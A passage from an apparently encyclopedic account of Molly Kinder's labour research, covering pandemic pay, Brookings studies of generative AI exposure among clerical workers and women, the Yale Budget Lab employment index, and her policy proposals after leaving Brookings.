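The most quoted comparison is between $27 billion in additional pay and a $1.5 trillion increase in shareholders' wealth. About half of that increase came from Amazon, whose shareholders gained $767 billion, according to CBS News. Amazon's workers also received the largest raise of any in the study, 10 percent after inflation. The comparison exaggerates what companies could have paid, because a company can't spend a rise in its share price on wages. The 22 companies did spend cash on dividends and buybacks, five times as much as they spent on additional pay.

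In 2020 Kinder urged companies to raise pay voluntarily and also called for new laws. By 2022 she and her co-authors expected little from companies' own promises. They recommended a higher minimum wage, stronger labor law, better public data on employers and more say for workers in how companies are run. The launch, recorded in Brookings' *Profits and the pandemic* (2022), featured two members of the Starbucks union and a keynote by Bharat Ramamurti, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council.

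## Generative AI research with Mark Muro and Xavier de Souza Briggs, and leaving Brookings in 2026

After years of studying people who had to work in person, Kinder turned to people who work at computers. From about 2023 she led a multiyear Brookings project on how generative AI was changing work. She had been at Brookings since 2019, so Platformer's description of her "three years" there fits only the AI project.

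Her main partners were two senior fellows, Mark Muro and Xavier de Souza Briggs. Muro studies regional economies and co-wrote the 2019 Brookings study that found a quarter of American jobs highly exposed to automation. Briggs works on social policy. TIME's *Molly Kinder, Mark Muro, & Xavier de Souza Briggs* credits him with a book on Moving to Opportunity, a federal experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighborhoods. The three do not say how they divided the work, but Kinder's long-standing interest in clerical workers and worker voice shows in it.

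The Omidyar Network, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA funded the project. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supplied the data for the main report, and one of its researchers gave advice. Most of these organizations sell AI or the chips it runs on, which is a reason for some caution about the results. Any bias is hard to predict, because a company may welcome a finding that its product is powerful but not one that it threatens jobs.

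### OpenAI's task ratings

In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (2024), Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues started from ratings of thousands of tasks in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had judged whether the model could at least halve the time each task takes. The combined ratings gave scores for 1,016 occupations. The Brookings team used OpenAI's middle estimate, which assumes that companies will build some of the extra software needed to make GPT-4 useful at work.

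Suppose a payroll clerk has ten tasks of equal weight. GPT-4 could halve the time for four of them on its own, and for two more with extra software. If each of those two counts as half a task, the clerk's exposure is five out of ten, or 50 percent. Every payroll clerk in the country then counts as having half their tasks exposed.

More than 30 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed to generative AI, and about 85 percent in occupations with at least a tenth. The share of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the cut-off, as in Kinder's studies of Phoenix and Indianapolis.

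The ranking of occupations is more informative, and it nearly reverses her earlier findings. In Indianapolis, she had found that high-risk jobs paid less than half as much as low-risk ones. In the 2024 data, the most exposed fields included computing, engineering, law and finance, while manual work was the least exposed. Older software mostly took over routine tasks, but GPT-4 could also write, analyze and program. Teachers and nurses were in the middle and could save substantial time on about a third of their tasks. A nurse, for example, might get help with records and care plans but not with inserting an IV.

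Clerical work ranked high in both sets of data. The team also labeled exposed tasks "more likely to automate" if GPT-4 could probably finish them without human oversight. Five sectors had both high exposure and many such tasks. Office and administrative support stood out because it employed nearly 19 million people, the great majority of them women. Jobs such as bookkeeper, bank teller and legal secretary had long offered women without a college degree decent pay and some chance of promotion.

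Across all occupations, 36 percent of women and 25 percent of men were in jobs with at least half their tasks exposed. If women hold about 47 percent of jobs, they make up roughly 56 percent of this highly exposed group. That is close to the 54 percent Kinder calculated for high-risk work in 2019 using quite different scores. But the group includes well-paid lawyers as well as payroll clerks, and a displaced lawyer probably has more savings and options than a displaced clerk.

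### The case for worker voice

Kinder and colleagues wanted workers to help decide how employers use AI. Their main example was the contract that Hollywood's writers won after striking in 2023. It limited what AI could replace and protected writers' pay and employment, without banning the technology.

Few exposed workers could do the same. In 2023, 10 percent of American workers and 6 percent of private-sector workers belonged to unions, which represented only about 1 percent of finance workers. Legal secretaries had no equivalent of the fast-food workers' campaign for a $15 minimum wage. The report calls this a "great mismatch" between the industries most exposed to AI and those where workers have power. Briggs and Kinder also discussed the problem on the AI+HI Project's podcast *The Great Mismatch*.

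Kinder and her colleagues argued that employers would benefit too, since staff often know why a new system will fail. Cordelia Cooper, the cashier who found her store's new system painful to use, had made much the same complaint in 2019. They cited as models European works councils, which give staff a say in how a workplace is run, and the councils of frontline workers that Los Angeles set up to monitor safety during the pandemic. They also suggested that governments attach conditions to their contracts and try out good practice on their own staff, nearly a third of whom belong to unions. The last idea seems the most practical, because it needs neither a new labor law nor widespread union organizing. However, it would do little for a bookkeeper at a private company, and Kinder and her colleagues conceded that it was not yet clear what government's solutions should be.

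On the day the report came out, Kinder, Muro and de Souza Briggs (2024) published an essay in TIME complaining that neither presidential candidate had addressed AI's effect on work.

### Why exposure is not job loss

Employers may choose not to use AI in a job that is exposed to it because they worry about privacy or legal risk, and where they do use it, it may make the worker more valuable. The report uses investor Roy Bahat's comparison of AI to a crane, which needs an operator and lets that person do far more.

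Exposure scores can also miss job losses. Fashion models score low because ChatGPT can't physically model clothes, but retailers can replace them with AI-generated pictures. The scores are based on GPT-4 and don't account for later AI models or new occupations that AI might create. They are useful for deciding which workers to watch, but employment data is needed to find out what has happened to those workers.

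Kinder turned to such data the following year, working with Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee of the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. They released their study on October 1, 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). They measured the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation, and tracked it with a dissimilarity index. To calculate the index, researchers add up the size of the change in each occupation's share, whether up or down, and divide by two.

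In a hypothetical economy, 50 percent of workers are clerks, 30 percent are nurses and 20 percent are builders. If the shares become 45, 30 and 25 percent, the changes add up to ten points and the index is half that, 5 percent. This is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix.

In the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, the mix of American jobs changed slightly faster than it had in the early years of computers and the internet. But the faster change began before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the main cause. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the researchers' summary for Brookings, adds that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and that unemployed people were not increasingly likely to come from exposed occupations.

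The study also helps explain why exposure had not turned into job losses. The authors compared the exposure scores with data on how people used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found little correlation. Coding dominated usage, while lawyers, doctors and bankers faced tighter rules. Radiologists were busier and better paid than ever, although AI could already outperform doctors at some of their work. The usage data come from one company whose product is especially popular with programmers, so they may understate use elsewhere. The authors were more worried about businesses that build AI into their own systems, because 77 percent of the tasks these businesses gave Claude were for automation.

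The authors say their method would detect a burning house but could miss a small fire on the stove. Friedman, a newsletter writer, makes a stronger criticism, arguing that job categories cannot show how AI changes the tasks within a job. A paralegal who now spends the day checking AI drafts is still counted as a paralegal. The index would also miss a general slump, because each occupation's share of employment would stay the same if every occupation shrank by a tenth. The study is good evidence that AI had not caused large shifts between occupations by mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about pay, workload or hiring.

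The authors did see more disruption among the youngest workers. In a 2025 Brookings podcast, *Are students and workers ready for AI?*, Kinder said that AI was probably contributing to graduates' trouble finding work, along with higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies. Research by others is mixed. A later Brookings review, which does not credit Kinder, cites a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag that found unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI.

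The Budget Lab planned to repeat its measurements monthly. In an update apparently from mid-2026, it again found only a modest effect on employment and no spike in job losses from automation, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

Brookings promoted Kinder to senior fellow between October 2024, when TIME called her a fellow, and December 2025. The promotion probably came by about October 2025, because NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, a report on the Yale study, already calls her a senior fellow.

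### "The Messy Middle"

In 2026 Kinder published an essay, "The Messy Middle", adapted from a memo to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. She divides the future into three periods, a scheme she credits to her colleague Palak Shah. Reality 1 is the present, in which the job market is mostly intact. In Reality 3, AI and robots can do nearly everything. Kinder doubts that this will come as soon as many people in Silicon Valley expect. She asks readers to picture an airport and count how many of its baggage handlers, cleaners, cooks and gate agents could be replaced by machines within ten years. Reality 2, the messy middle, comes between the two and could last for decades. Most jobs survive it, but the losses are in some of the best-paid office work.

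Kinder reasons from the history of computers, which replaced much of a legal secretary's typing and scheduling but made the lawyer more productive and more in demand. If AI can also do the lawyer's thinking, that pattern may reverse. She imagines a law firm that keeps its partners but hires few junior staff because AI does the research and drafting. She grants that cheaper legal work might increase demand for lawyers, and she calls her prediction a claim about a mechanism that does not yet appear in the data.

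She expects a fierce political reaction, and compares it with the loss of factory jobs. By her count, manufacturing lost about 8 million jobs over three decades while the economy added more than five times as many, but the losses severely damaged particular towns. A professional who goes from earning $250,000 to a $50,000 service job loses 80 percent of their pay, while a factory worker who went from $60,000 to $35,000 lost about 42 percent. Displaced professionals also vote at high rates and know people in power.

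The essay describes two people who had each earned about $200,000. One, a senior official at USAID, where Kinder had once worked, lost her job when the government dismantled the agency. Her best option was teaching, at a 60 percent pay cut. The other, a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his sixties, was driving for Uber and making $30,000 to $40,000. Neither lost a job to AI, and although their stories illustrate how hard such a fall in income would be, they can't be used to estimate how many people will suffer one.

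Kinder has also described the likely victims differently. *What Deindustrialization Did to Men, AI May Do to Women*, by humanistxyz, quotes her prediction that most of those about to lose their jobs are women with high school degrees. This fits the 2024 findings on clerical work better than the essay's examples of consultants and software engineers do. Both groups may be at risk, but they need different help, and payroll clerks have much less political influence than lawyers.

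Casey Newton, who runs Platformer, raised an objection from James Manyika of Google with Kinder. Newton paraphrased Manyika as saying that automating a task is different from automating a job, and that the change will probably be slow. Kinder agreed that some parts of knowledge work, such as building relationships, are hard to automate, and that cheaper services may create more demand. But she thought Manyika was looking at the present. She said doctors are happy to hand over note-taking but fear AI that diagnoses better than they do. She added that she had spent the first 15 years of her career mostly typing at a computer.

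Her reply is most persuasive for junior staff, who have few of the personal duties that protect senior staff. It is weaker for doctors, because the radiologists in her 2025 article were thriving even though AI had become good at the central part of their job. The disagreement is largely about how soon AI will take over most of a job's tasks, and whether demand will then grow fast enough to keep people employed.

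### Basic income and her alternatives

Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Kinder argues that in the messy middle no size of payment would be right. A small payment would leave a displaced software engineer far below their old salary and just as angry. A payment big enough to replace that salary would also go to nurses, builders and police officers, and many of them would stop doing work the country still needs. Employers would have to raise wages enormously to keep them. Kinder draws here on her pandemic research, because most of the essential workers of 2020 are in jobs AI cannot yet do.

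This is a strong argument against the six-figure checks she describes, but most of it does not apply to a modest payment. People keep a universal payment when they take a job, so a small one gives them little reason not to work. A government could also combine it with help for displaced workers. Paying only displaced workers, as Kinder prefers, can discourage work more if they lose the money when they find a job.

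Wage insurance avoids that problem because it goes to people who have taken a new job at lower pay. Kinder wants it for older workers and has not specified a rate. If it covered, for example, half the lost wages of someone whose pay fell from $200,000 to $40,000, it would cost $80,000 a year. A real program would almost certainly need a cap, which would leave high earners with most of their loss.

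Her most original proposal is a workforce reinvestment fund. Sectors that cut jobs for young people would have to pay in, and employers would get the money back only by offering white-collar apprenticeships. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, adopted the idea, and Kinder says it was "wildly popular" in polling by the economist David Autor. The fund would give companies a reason to train people whose first tasks AI can do more cheaply. Deciding who pays is difficult because employers also cut junior hiring in recessions, when a charge would hurt companies that were already struggling. A charge on whole sectors would also fall on firms that had kept hiring, unless their existing training earned the money back.

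If good jobs became scarce anyway, Kinder would want the government to create white-collar jobs, perhaps to work on social problems. She has not decided what these jobs would pay or how they would be organized.

### Leaving Brookings

Kinder told Platformer in June 2026 that she was leaving Brookings because there was plenty of analysis of AI and jobs but hardly any plans. She said AI was advancing faster than she had expected three years earlier, and that she felt "somewhat on the sidelines" at a think tank. She wanted to work on solutions, and said her new organization would run experiments on creating good jobs. She offered to announce its name and plans in a few months. Searches in early December 2026 found no sign that it had been named or launched.

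After leaving Brookings, Kinder wrote the essay "Enough with the Human Claw Machine" in October 2026. Searches did not turn up the original, so this account relies on the summary by Neely (2026) in *People are not interchangeable units in an AI workforce redesign (Molly Kinder)*. Kinder objects to plans that move people from jobs AI will take into jobs that remain, as a claw machine picks up toys and drops them elsewhere. She had interviewed dozens of recent graduates and clerical workers, and none wanted to retrain for a data center job. Retraining did suit one person she spoke to, an electrician's apprentice.

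The essay also cites the sociologist Jennie Brand, who finds that displaced workers suffer lasting harm even when their next job pays the same, partly because they lose the relationships they had built at work. Wage insurance cannot make up for that loss. Brand's finding gives more support to the part of Kinder's program that expects employers to retain staff or find them new roles before letting them go.
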